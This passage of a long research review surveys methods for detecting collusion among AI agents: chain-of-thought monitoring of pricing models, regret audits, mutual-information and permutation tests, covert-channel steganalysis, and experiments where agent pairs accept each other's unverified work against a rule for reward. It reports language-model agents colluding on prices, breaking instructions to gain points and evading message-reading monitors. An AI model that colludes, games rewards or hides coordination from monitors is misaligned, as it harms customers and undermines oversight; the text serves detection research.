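The first two rows are evidence against the idea that the model simply names high prices by default, because the same model charged the competitive price when its instructions gave it no reason to consider the future. The result for unequal data also fits tacit coordination. The low prices against Q-learners are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of program cannot follow each other's signals, but a language model may also have lowered its price simply because its rival's price was low.

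Coordination did not weaken steadily as sellers were added. Three sellers charged more than two, relative to the competitive price, though they took longer to settle. This may be partly because three sellers had more room to raise prices. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the price that maximises joint profit is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three. Keppo and colleagues found weaker and less stable coordination with four sellers, and none that lasted with five.

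Data from real markets also suggest that high prices are less likely when sellers use different algorithms. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software increased margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. But sellers that use identical algorithms are also more prone to naive collusion, so their high prices are not necessarily a sign of tacit coordination.

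### Stated reasoning and collusive prices

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they choose a price. This text, the chain of thought, might reveal whether a seller is coordinating. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in markets of two sellers, and with eight of them in markets of three. Each run lasted 300 rounds. They measured collusion by

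Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint maximum profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means competitive profit and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would.

Lee and Park also measured how well a model's stated reasons matched its behaviour. In the runs with two sellers, another language model read the reasoning and listed the causes mentioned there, such as "my competitor's price affects my price". They then analysed the series of prices, sales and profits, partly with a Granger test, which checks whether earlier values of one series improve predictions of another. The match score is 1 if the stated and measured causes are identical.

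| Model | Δ with two sellers | Δ with three sellers | Match score with two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The other five models, all open, earned less than the competitive profit. GPT-5 had the highest match score and the second-highest level of collusion, so an accurate account of what drives its prices did not mean that it was competing. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between collusion and the match score was −0.30, which is not statistically significant. With so few models, even a correlation of −0.6 would not have been significant, so the result does not show that the two are unrelated.

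The figures for three sellers are particularly uncertain. With the instructions that emphasised profit, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Δ averaged 0.41 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The match score may also miss links between sellers when prices are steady, since a Granger test needs prices to vary. A seller that always charges the same high price because it fears its rival's response would show no measurable link to that rival.

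Lee and Park separately compared the intentions that models stated with those that their prices implied. Agreement was closest for the two Claude models, which priced cooperatively when they stated a cooperative intention. A monitor could therefore have noticed the coordination just by reading what Sonnet wrote. The data are mainly evidence against monitoring for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour, and weaker evidence against monitoring for stated cooperation. However, Lee and Park's measure of intention is crude, because it treats a price as cooperative if it is above the rival's last price and neutral if the two are about equal. Two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price would therefore count as neutral.

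### An audit of one seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that uses neither the seller's reasoning nor its program. It also does not require a model of the whole group. The auditor needs one seller's prices, its sales and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose each price. From these, the auditor estimates the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned per round by replacing some of its prices with others:

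regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit a price p would have earned in that round, given what the rivals actually charged. The rule σ replaces each price with a fixed alternative wherever it occurs.

Suppose a seller's cost is $10 per unit. Over 50 busy rounds, it charges $60 and sells 20 units in total, for a profit of $1,000. At $50, it would have sold 27 units and earned $1,080. Over 50 quiet rounds, it charges $30, sells 30 units in total and earns $600, and no other price would have earned more. If $50 is the best replacement for $60, the seller's regret is $80 over the 100 rounds, or $0.80 per round.

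This measure, calibrated regret, is stricter than a comparison with the best single price. Charging $50 in every round would have earned $1,080 in the busy rounds and, if the seller had sold 10 units in the quiet ones, another $400. That total of $1,480 is less than the $1,600 the seller actually earned. If no other single price would have earned more than $1,600, the seller has no regret under the simpler comparison, even though it overpriced in the busy rounds.

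Sellers that coordinate have regret because the audit holds their rivals' actual prices fixed and so ignores any retaliation. By this measure, a seller that keeps its price high only to avoid retaliation could have earned more in each round by undercutting. A seller that responds well to the market has little regret, even if its prices closely follow its rivals' prices. Hotels that all charge more on busy weekdays can therefore pass the audit.

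The auditor cannot observe what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge, so the original audit requires the algorithm to try every price with some small probability. If the algorithm charges a price in 1% of rounds, the audit counts each sale at that price 100 times to make up for the rounds at other prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement. For a price that the seller never tries, its audit assumes the highest demand that the data allow, so missing information counts against the seller.

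Rare prices make the estimates noisy, so the audit needs a great deal of data. The guarantee in both papers holds if

T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, r is the permitted regret, α is the permitted error rate and π is the smallest probability with which the seller chooses any price it uses. With this many rounds, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. With ten prices up to $100, a permitted regret of $5, an error rate of 5% and a π of 1%, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds.

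A permitted regret of $5 may also be far too high. In one of the examples in the two papers, with prices scaled up to $100, two sellers have costs of $10 and $20, and buyers value each product at between $0 and $100. The competitive prices are about $50 and $55. If the sellers charge $60 and $65 instead, the first earns $16.94 per buyer but could earn $17.55 by going back to $50, so its regret is only $0.61. To guarantee that the audit detects this, the permitted regret would have to be about $0.30, and the formula would then require nearly two trillion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and consider the audit most suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

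Uncertainty about costs is a more basic problem, as it was with the highway bids. If the auditor knows only a range of possible costs, the audit uses the cost that makes the seller's regret smallest. In the 2025 paper, two simple Q-learners in this market settled on prices of $60 and $65 in most of 100 simulations of a million rounds each. At the first seller's true cost of $10, its estimated regret was about $1.20, including losses from its continuing experiments. At an assumed cost of $30, the estimate was about $0.30. With a threshold of $0.60, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor's range included $30.

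A seller can also fail the audit without any shared understanding. These Q-learners failed without punishing anyone, and a seller with a badly written algorithm could fail too. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are readily available, so a ban on poor ones would be a small burden on firms. That argument may justify a rule for sellers, but a failed audit is still not specific evidence of collusion.

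*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that two sellers can reach prices close to the monopoly level even when neither seller's strategy contains a threat. One seller commits to an algorithm that guarantees low regret, and the other then chooses its strategy to maximise its own profit against that algorithm. The first seller learns to respond well to its rival's prices, and the second has an interest in keeping its own prices high.

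Hartline and colleagues reply that the two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while prices remain above the competitive level, so an audit of both would catch the second seller. They also show why the stricter measure matters, using an example in which neither seller has private information. One seller leads the other to high prices and both earn more than they would under competition, yet neither could have done better with any single fixed price. The reply depends on auditing every seller in the market. An auditor who sees only the first seller's data would pass that seller, although its customers pay nearly the monopoly price.

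## Mutual information between players' actions in games

The regret audit of Hartline and colleagues requires a seller's sales and at least a range for its costs. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) proposes a test that requires only a record of the players' actions. Most competitive games do not let players share information, so if one player's moves help an observer predict another's, the two may have a private link. Bonjour and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much the moves reveal about each other. They report that the test detects varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where everyone moves at once, and that it also works in poker, where players act in turn and cannot see each other's cards.

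### Measuring the link between two players

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one player's move reduces an observer's uncertainty about the other's. For two moves A and B,

I(A;B) = Σ P(a,b) × ln[P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The sum runs over all combinations of moves. It is 0 if the moves are independent, and it is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, give the example of two linked coins that each land heads half the time but match 80% of the time. Each coin looks fair by itself, so the link can be seen only by recording both together. Their mutual information is 0.19 nats.

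Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors for a prize that goes to whoever wins the most comparisons. Players A and B secretly agree that B will help A win. B plays the move that loses to A's in 60% of rounds and each of the other two moves in 20%. If A plays every move equally often, 150 rounds look like this on average:

| | B plays rock | B plays paper | B plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
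| A plays rock | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A plays paper | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| A plays scissors | 10 | 30 | 10 |

B also plays every move equally often, so independent players would produce each combination about 16.7 times. The three combinations in which B loses are 1.8 times as common as that and the other six are 0.6 times as common. The mutual information is

0.6 × ln 1.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.148 nats

The fraction inside the logarithm is a likelihood ratio that compares this table with independent play. Mutual information is therefore the average amount each round adds to the logarithm of the total ratio. After 50 rounds of collusion, a typical ratio is e^(50 × 0.148), or about 1,660. This calculation uses independent play as the null model, but innocent players often do not play independently.

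### Information that both players can see

Suppose instead that A and B have no contact and both respond to the third player's last move. Each has an 80% chance of playing the move that would have beaten it and a 10% chance of playing each of the other two. If the third player uses all three moves equally often, A and B make the same move in 66% of rounds. The mutual information between their moves is 0.22 nats, more than the colluding pair had.

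The remedy is to compute mutual information separately for each state of the public information C, and then average:

I(A;B|C) = Σ P(a,b,c) × ln[P(a,b|c) / (P(a|c) × P(b|c))]

This conditional mutual information is 0 exactly when the two moves are independent given C. It is 0 for the innocent pair if C is the third player's last move.

In a game with simultaneous moves, C can include every earlier move by every player. Given C, players without a private link choose independently in each round, so any remaining mutual information must come from something hidden, such as a message, a secret plan or a shared random seed. As with full price histories, conditioning on every earlier move makes the test miss tacit coordination.

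Poker is harder because the players act in turn. A raise by one player often makes the next one fold, even in honest play. If the analyst includes the raise in C, the mutual information between the two actions is zero whether or not the players are colluding. It is more useful to test whether the second player's action depends on the first player's hidden cards, given the public information and the second player's own cards. In honest play it should not. An online poker site records every hand, so it could run this test.

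### Positive estimates from independent players

An analyst has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of rounds. Even if two players choose independently, some combinations of actions will, by chance, occur more often than expected. Estimated mutual information cannot be negative, so these deviations do not cancel out, and the estimate is too high on average.

The size of this bias follows from a result about entropy, which measures the uncertainty about a variable. As the documentation for *minet*, a software package for inferring gene networks, explains, entropy estimated from N observations is too low by about (k − 1)/(2N), where k is the number of possible values. Mutual information equals the entropy of A plus the entropy of B minus their joint entropy. In a table with r rows and c columns, the joint entropy has r × c possible values and therefore the largest error, so

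bias ≈ [(rc − 1) − (r − 1) − (c − 1)] / (2N) = (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N)

For a 3 by 3 table and 50 rounds, this is 4/100 = 0.04 nats. Estimates vary from pair to pair, and about one independent pair in twenty will exceed 0.095 nats. The colluding pair above would average about 0.19 nats and exceed 0.095 nearly nine times in ten. Fifty rounds are therefore enough to detect a link as strong as theirs, but a pair with a true value of 0.02 nats would be hard to tell from an independent one.

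Conditioning on public information increases the bias because it divides the same rounds among more tables. If C is the third player's last move, there are three tables and the bias is 0.12 nats. If C is the last move of all three players, there are 27 tables and the formula gives a bias of 1.08 nats, which is nearly the maximum possible mutual information for three moves (ln 3, or 1.10 nats). The formula is inaccurate with fewer than two rounds per table, but the estimate is clearly useless. Reducing the bias to 0.01 nats with 27 tables would take 5,400 rounds.

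### Shuffled rounds and drifting play

A permutation test that shuffles B's moves across rounds accounts for the bias without a formula. The shuffled data have the same number of rounds and the same frequencies of moves, so they have the same upward bias but no link between the players. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles, because the original order counts as one of the results. If the test conditions on C, the analyst must shuffle B's moves only among rounds with the same value of C.

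Some researchers correct the estimate by subtracting the shuffled average. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of the brain's responses to stimuli, does this with 100 random orders. According to the paper, the correction matters most when the true mutual information is low, and it slightly underestimates high values.

Shuffling rounds is valid only if the rounds are interchangeable, which they are not when play changes over time. Suppose A and B play 100 rounds without any contact. Both favour rock in the first 50 and paper in the last 50, choosing the favourite 80% of the time and each other move 10% of the time. Their moves are independent within each half, but the mutual information over the whole game is 0.16 nats. Shuffling across all 100 rounds removes the shared change in habits, so nearly all the shuffled values will be lower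 and the players will appear to be colluding. This error is especially likely with learning agents, because two agents learning the same game may change their habits at about the same time.

In this example the analyst could shuffle each half separately. When play changes gradually, shuffling within short blocks of rounds or shifting one player's sequence by a few rounds keeps most of the slow trend but breaks any link between moves in the same round. A long shift can mislead, because shifting B's moves by 50 rounds would match B's paper phase with A's rock phase and produce just as much mutual information as before. But using only short shifts limits the number of comparisons. Shifts of up to five rounds in either direction give only ten, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/11.

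In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had to separate coordination from shared trends in groups of language models. In the main experiments, ten agents each proposed a whole number, aiming for a total that matched a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages or see each other's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. This feedback is a common cause that can make all the guesses rise or fall together. Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess and sorted the results into two categories, which reduces the small-sample bias. One set of shuffles broke the link between guesses and particular agents. Another shifted the agents' sequences in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but removed its alignment with the others. As a further check, Riedl removed the trend over time and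 shuffled blocks of rounds.

Riedl's measures go beyond the mutual information between two moves by testing whether agents jointly predict the group's next result better than they do separately. Riedl found that agents complemented one another in pursuit of the goal when each had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do, and concludes that temporal dynamics alone do not explain the results. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that groups performed better only when they combined integration with differentiation. The agents coordinated without messages, but they did not collude, because their task was to reach the target together.

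### Agents that use tools

Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) applied mutual information to language-model agents. According to Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Tailor's method uses only the agents' visible behaviour and was tested on agents without tools and a fixed family of hidden signals. Ghanem proposes a detector for agents that use tools, remember earlier sessions and work for different organisations. These organisations cannot inspect each other's models, so detectors that read model internals are ruled out.

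Ghanem's proposed detector estimates the mutual information between agents' outputs and an outcome, such as which supplier wins a contract, over many runs. It also runs a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities, and it looks for unusual wording, timing and sequences of tool calls. A trained classifier combines these measurements into one score. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% or 0.1%, the detector scores control runs without collusion and flags only runs that score above 99% or 99.9% of them. Ghanem labels all the numerical results as placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how much collusion the detector would catch.

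The monitor has to rely mainly on the control runs. In an auction, an honest low bid helps determine who wins, so outputs and outcomes have mutual information even without collusion, whereas Ghanem assumes they have almost none. The identity shuffle has a similar weakness, because an honest supplier with low costs will win more often than its rivals. Control runs can correct for both problems if they have the same mix of tasks, costs and models as the runs under suspicion. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the monitor needs at least 999 control runs.

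Measuring recall requires runs with known collusion. Ghanem plans to create these by giving some agents an incentive to coordinate, but the incentive may not be enough to make them do so. *Colosseum* distinguishes the collusion that a prompt specifies from the collusion that appears in agents' conversations and actions, because language models don't always follow their prompts. If some of the agents labeled as colluders never coordinate, the measured recall of a good detector will be too low.

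Ghanem also derives a limit that applies to any detector with the same access:

recall ≤ false-positive rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy between innocent and collusive records, which is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of innocence when the agents are innocent. If ε is 0.005, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can have a recall of at most 6%. Over 100 independent rounds of this kind, ε adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. A monitor benefits from this only if it can link an agent's records from different sessions, which Ghanem recommends trying.

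### What actions alone cannot separate

Mutual information measures how closely two players' moves are related, not whether one player is helping the other. If B won 60% of rounds against A instead of losing 60%, the mutual information would still be 0.148 nats, even though B would be taking points from A. An analyst therefore also has to check who gains. Collusion can also produce no mutual information. If A always plays rock and B always plays scissors, B gives A a win every round, but the mutual information is zero because neither player's moves vary.

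One player can clearly benefit from another's sacrifices without any collusion. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament between programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. The leaders' routines for correcting errors happened to trigger exploitable behaviour in three other programs, which made those programs look as if they had been entered to help the leaders. The paper calls collusion "essentially undetectable" in such cases, because the behaviour that triggers it is reasonable for any program trying to win.

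An intervention can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same record. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, tested one in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all run by the same language model. In some markets, two sellers had a private convention that gave the wording of one seller's messages a hidden meaning for the other. Denamganaï replayed the second seller's decisions after rewording the messages without changing their ordinary meaning, then repeated the test with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that had the public history but not the seller's private instructions or memory. If the rewording changes the second seller's decisions but not the outsider's, the two sellers probably have a private channel.

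The measure is the change in the partner's choices minus the change in the outsider's, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.59 with the private convention alone (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75) and close to zero in markets without one. By contrast, a language model that read every seller's messages flagged 6 of the 10 markets with the private convention and 9 of the 10 with no collusion, because honest sellers also talked openly about minimum prices.

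The test missed sellers that had a joint reward and exchanged only neutral messages, because they had no private channel for it to find. Denamganaï considers their behavior a form of collusion. The test would also miss a convention based on a message's meaning, since rewording preserves that meaning. The cases it detected were fairly easy, because the experimenter had scripted one seller's messages and told the other what they meant. If two agents instead shared a convention through their common weights, the outsider, which has the same weights, could also respond to the rewording, and this would shrink the measured difference.

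## Pairs of agents that approve each other's unverified work

In Denamganaï's markets, the experimenter wrote the sellers' private convention. Shi, Zhang and Yang instead studied pairs of agents that came to break a rule together without anyone telling them to, in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). They call this collusion. If collusion requires a shared understanding, whether a pair colluded depends on how the two agents came to break the rule, which often can't be determined from a record of their decisions.

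### A rule that the agents cannot satisfy

Two agents go through ten episodes together. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as checking code for bugs, and the software logs every tool it uses. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log. But each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same game, reports that logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters. The agents can therefore comply with the rule only by rejecting each other's work.

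The reward favours accepting whenever the partner's work is more likely to be correct than not. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on the agent's work is right. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). When Luo and colleagues ran the game with the model Qwen3.6-27B, 87% of the work was correct, so accepting would earn 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. The instructions ask agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so accepting without the log clearly breaks the rule. After each episode, both agents learn which verdicts were right, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

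Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita adds that this happened in 66% of all episodes and became the norm in 79% of runs. Luo and colleagues calculated separate rates for each model from the published records, using 10 of the 50 task sequences:

| Model | Episodes in which both accept | Runs in which this becomes lasting |
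|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 10% |

Each row covers only ten runs, so small differences mean little. Skill at the tasks did not prevent joint acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and had one of the highest rates of joint acceptance, which fits the incentive, because an agent loses more by rejecting the work of a more accurate partner. But Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and seldom broke the rule, so the incentive does not fully explain the differences between models.

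### Three routes to joint acceptance

Shi and colleagues found three ways in which pairs came to approve each other's unverified work, and Rzeczpospolita reports which model used each one most. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents negotiated openly in 90% of runs, agreeing that both should accept because the full log would not fit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically accepted first and got the points, and the other then lowered its own standards (62.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly decided separately, without saying so, to ignore the rule (68%).

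Open negotiation is collusion by any of the usual definitions. An agent that follows the other's lead may be coordinating tacitly, but it has also been told repeatedly that its rejections were wrong, and might have started accepting anyway. An experimenter could test this by hiding the first agent's verdicts from the second and checking whether the second still starts accepting.

The silent route looks most like independent action with common causes. Both agents have the same weights, face the same impossible rule and get the same kind of feedback. Their private notes show how each could start accepting work without the log on its own. In the published records, all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first did so. Luo and colleagues report that after such a note, an agent that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode in 97.2% of cases, and that this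 never happened after any other note.

The agents also don't need an understanding with each other, because each earns the points for its own verdict whatever its partner does. A cartel member, by contrast, profits from a high price only if its rivals keep their prices high too. Unlike in the coordination tasks of Aharon and colleagues, the agents have no reason to look for a focal point, because the game awards no points for matching.

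A pair that started silently could still begin to coordinate later. Once both agents have accepted, each can see that its partner is ignoring the rule and that this earns it points. Each might then keep accepting so that its partner does the same. An agent doing this should stop when its partner stops.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to base its verdicts on the evidence it had received, which cut joint acceptance from 65% of episodes to 1%. They then paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69%, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 5.5. For this model, then, accepting depends little on whether the partner also accepts, and the silent route is better described as two agents learning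 the same bad habit. The experiment did not include Claude Opus 4.6, the model that took this route most often.

Approving unverified work does harm whether or not it is collusion. About 13% of the work in the untrained pairs was faulty, and the agents accepted roughly four fifths of that faulty work.

### Joint acceptance and the product of separate rates

If each agent accepts 80% of the time and their verdicts are independent, both accept in 64% of episodes. Joint acceptance at that rate is therefore no sign of collusion, but a rate above the product of the separate rates is evidence of a link. As with the ten options, a match on the rarer choice is stronger evidence. If linked agents always gave the same verdict, a joint acceptance would multiply the odds of a link by only 1.25, while a joint rejection would multiply them by 5.

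The separate rates have to come from the same stage of the agents' shared history. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a shorter version of the game with three models. In 15 new pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents, each agent accepted in about 79% of its verdicts over five episodes. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept in about 63% of episodes, but both accepted in 79%. The counts are what one would expect if every agent rejected in the first episode and almost always accepted afterwards. The gap would then come from the agents learning to accept at the same speed, and there would be no excess of joint acceptances within any single episode.

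The Qwen3.6-27B pairs of Luo and colleagues show the same effect. Over all ten episodes, each agent accepted in 72.5% of its verdicts. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept in about 53% of episodes, but both accepted in 65%. However, no agent accepted in the first episode, and from the sixth onwards both accepted in all but one case. In episodes two to five, the published counts imply that each agent accepted about 58% of the time, so independent agents would both accept about 34% of the time. Both accepted in 40%, an excess of only two or three episodes out of 40, which could easily be chance.

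Conditioning on too much hides coordination here, as it does with the sellers' price histories. The analyst should condition on the history from before the episode and leave out the episode's messages, which may contain the agreement.

Even then, agents that accept every time show no excess joint acceptance, whether or not they have an agreement. Cahyono studied five Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pairs that had started with an explicit agreement and ten that had not. After the reward silently stopped, both agents in every pair accepted in every episode, so no statistic computed from those verdicts could distinguish the two groups.

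### Removing the reward, the partner and the memory

To find out what keeps joint acceptance going, Cahyono saved each pair's history at its second joint acceptance and then resumed it with one thing changed. Each of three models contributed 15 histories. As in the forced price cut, the same past continues both with and without the change, so a difference between the two is unlikely to come from how the pair began. These were the results over the next three to five episodes:

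| Change | What Cahyono measured | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | Both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and one agent is replaced | Both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and one agent is replaced | Remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | Both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
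| Complete logs can be sent | Faulty work accepted | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 2 of 45 |

Most agents kept accepting after the reward stopped. They also did not reliably stop when they lost 10 points for each acceptance without the log. Under that penalty, joint acceptance stayed at 66% for GPT-6-Luna and near 100% for the other two models. When a message also named the violation, joint acceptance fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% and 86% for the others. Agents that worked out in each episode which verdict earned the most points should have gone back to rejecting, so these results favour a standing agreement or a learned habit as the explanation. Agents that keep accepting when they gain nothing also hardly fit a definition of collusion that requires a gain.

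Replacing one agent helps distinguish an agreement from a habit. An agent that accepted because of an agreement should stop when a newcomer takes its partner's place and rejects its work. Without the reward, the newcomers never accepted, but the remaining agents mostly kept accepting. They did not know about the replacement, so they might have thought the agreement still held. But GPT-6-Luna accepted just as often (73%) when Cahyono announced the replacement. This suggests that GPT-6-Luna accepted out of habit, and DeepSeek's 99% acceptance rate suggests the same for DeepSeek. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 56%, so its partner seems to have mattered more, though the newcomer's messages may simply have reminded it of the rule.

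While the reward continued, joint acceptance came back after an agent was replaced. It formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent, but in only 2 of 15 with two new agents. The agents' separate acceptance rates suggest that it returned faster mainly because the experienced agent was already accepting, not because it influenced the newcomer. Newcomers accepted in 40% of their verdicts, compared with 31% for agents in entirely new pairs, and the difference was not consistent across histories. Experienced agents accepted in 75%, so if the two agents decided independently, both would accept 30% of the time, close to the observed 33%. For two new agents, the same calculation gives 10%, and the observed rate was 12%. Gemini newcomers, however, accepted in 49% of their verdicts beside an experienced agent and in 22% without one, which is better evidence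 that they followed its lead.

Wiping both agents' memories ended joint acceptance in every history. Shared weights are therefore not enough to cause it, since agents with the same weights and no memory rejected the work. The result does not show whether the agents had an agreement or a habit, because memory can store either.

In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono varied how many recent episodes the agents could remember after the reward stopped. With two episodes in memory, joint acceptance ended at once, even though those episodes included a joint acceptance. With five episodes, it fell gradually to zero as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and with the full history it stayed at 72%. If the agents had sustained joint acceptance by watching each other, their recent acceptances should have been enough to keep it going. The result favours the explanation that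 they kept accepting because of what they had learned from the reward.

In the last test, Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made one agent's work faulty. If the agents had a pact to approve anything, the partner would still have accepted the work, but partners almost always rejected it. GPT-6-Luna agents also refused to lie for each other. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, and an honest answer would lose the partner 10 points, none of the 60 answers was false.

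Cahyono's test used only faulty work, so it does not show that agents would wait for the log before accepting good work. This weakens Cahyono's conclusion that repairing the channel ends collusion. When Luo and colleagues gave untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents a channel wide enough for the log, the agents still accepted work without a complete log in 35% of verdicts, even when minor formatting differences did not count.

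The effects of an intervention may also depend on the task. In a small trial with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the reward had stopped nearly ended joint acceptance (1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the code tasks). Shi and colleagues found that the reason for the reward matters too. According to Rzeczpospolita, joint acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when the agents earned points for accepting work whether or not it was correct. These agents apparently broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as an accurate judgment of the work.

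### Plans in messages and regret in actions

In the verification game, an agent can carry out an agreement with a single verdict. In more complicated tasks, agents may plan to collude and then fail, or gain at others' expense without any visible plan. *Colosseum* therefore measures messages and actions separately. In its tasks, groups of agents divide up software work, schedule meetings or move patients and supplies between hospitals. Each agent has a known reward, and all are supposed to maximise the total reward of the group.

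The measure of actions starts from each agent's regret, defined as

regret of agent i = best reward i could have had by changing only its own action − i's actual reward

An auditor who suspects a coalition then computes

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose two suspected agents have regrets of 0.05 and 0.15, and two others have regrets of 0.30 and 0.40. The averages are 0.10 and 0.35, so the coalition advantage is 0.25. The warning sign here is low regret in the coalition compared with everyone else, because its members may have taken the best tasks for themselves. Hartline and colleagues' audit, by contrast, looked for high regret, because a seller in a cartel passes up the profit from undercutting.

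Another language model reads the agents' messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The audit compared runs in which two agents had a private channel with runs in which all messages were public. In one version, the two agents had only their ordinary instructions, while in the other, the auditors told them to maximise their own combined reward.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the coalition |
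|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

*Colosseum* interprets the first column as mostly hidden collusion, visible in actions but not in messages. The evidence for this is weak. If the private channel had no effect and the advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 models would show a rise about a third of the time, and at least 15 would about 1% of the time. A rise may also be innocent, since two agents can use a private channel to avoid duplicating each other's work. *Colosseum* acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication.

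The two measures often gave different results. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the changes in coalition advantage and in message score was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to favour the coalition, so neither measure could replace the other. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose actions that did not benefit the coalition, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". In an earlier version of the audit, the judge rated two Kimi-K2 models as collusive although their actions did not support this rating, and it missed coalitions of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that gained an advantage.

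Agents may fail to carry out a plan because they coordinate badly or because they lack the power to do it. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments, which had fewer actions available, often did not.

A message proposing a plan is therefore good evidence that the agents shared an understanding, but weaker evidence that they acted on it. A coalition advantage shows who gained, but not whether they had agreed to anything. Cahyono's data may overstate how reliably agents keep explicit agreements, because the study saved only pairs that had already accepted each other's work twice. It therefore omits pairs that agreed to accept each other's work but never did.

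## Hidden coalitions in committees of language-model agents

*Colosseum* looked for coalitions in agents' messages and actions. Both can look innocent if the colluders plan in private and then argue for a defensible option in public. An operator who runs the agents' models can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Rose and colleagues developed HELIOS, a framework for detecting collusion from the activations of several agents together. They tested their detectors on their own benchmark, NARCBench (Neural Activation Reading for Collusion Benchmark).

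### Committees with two colluders

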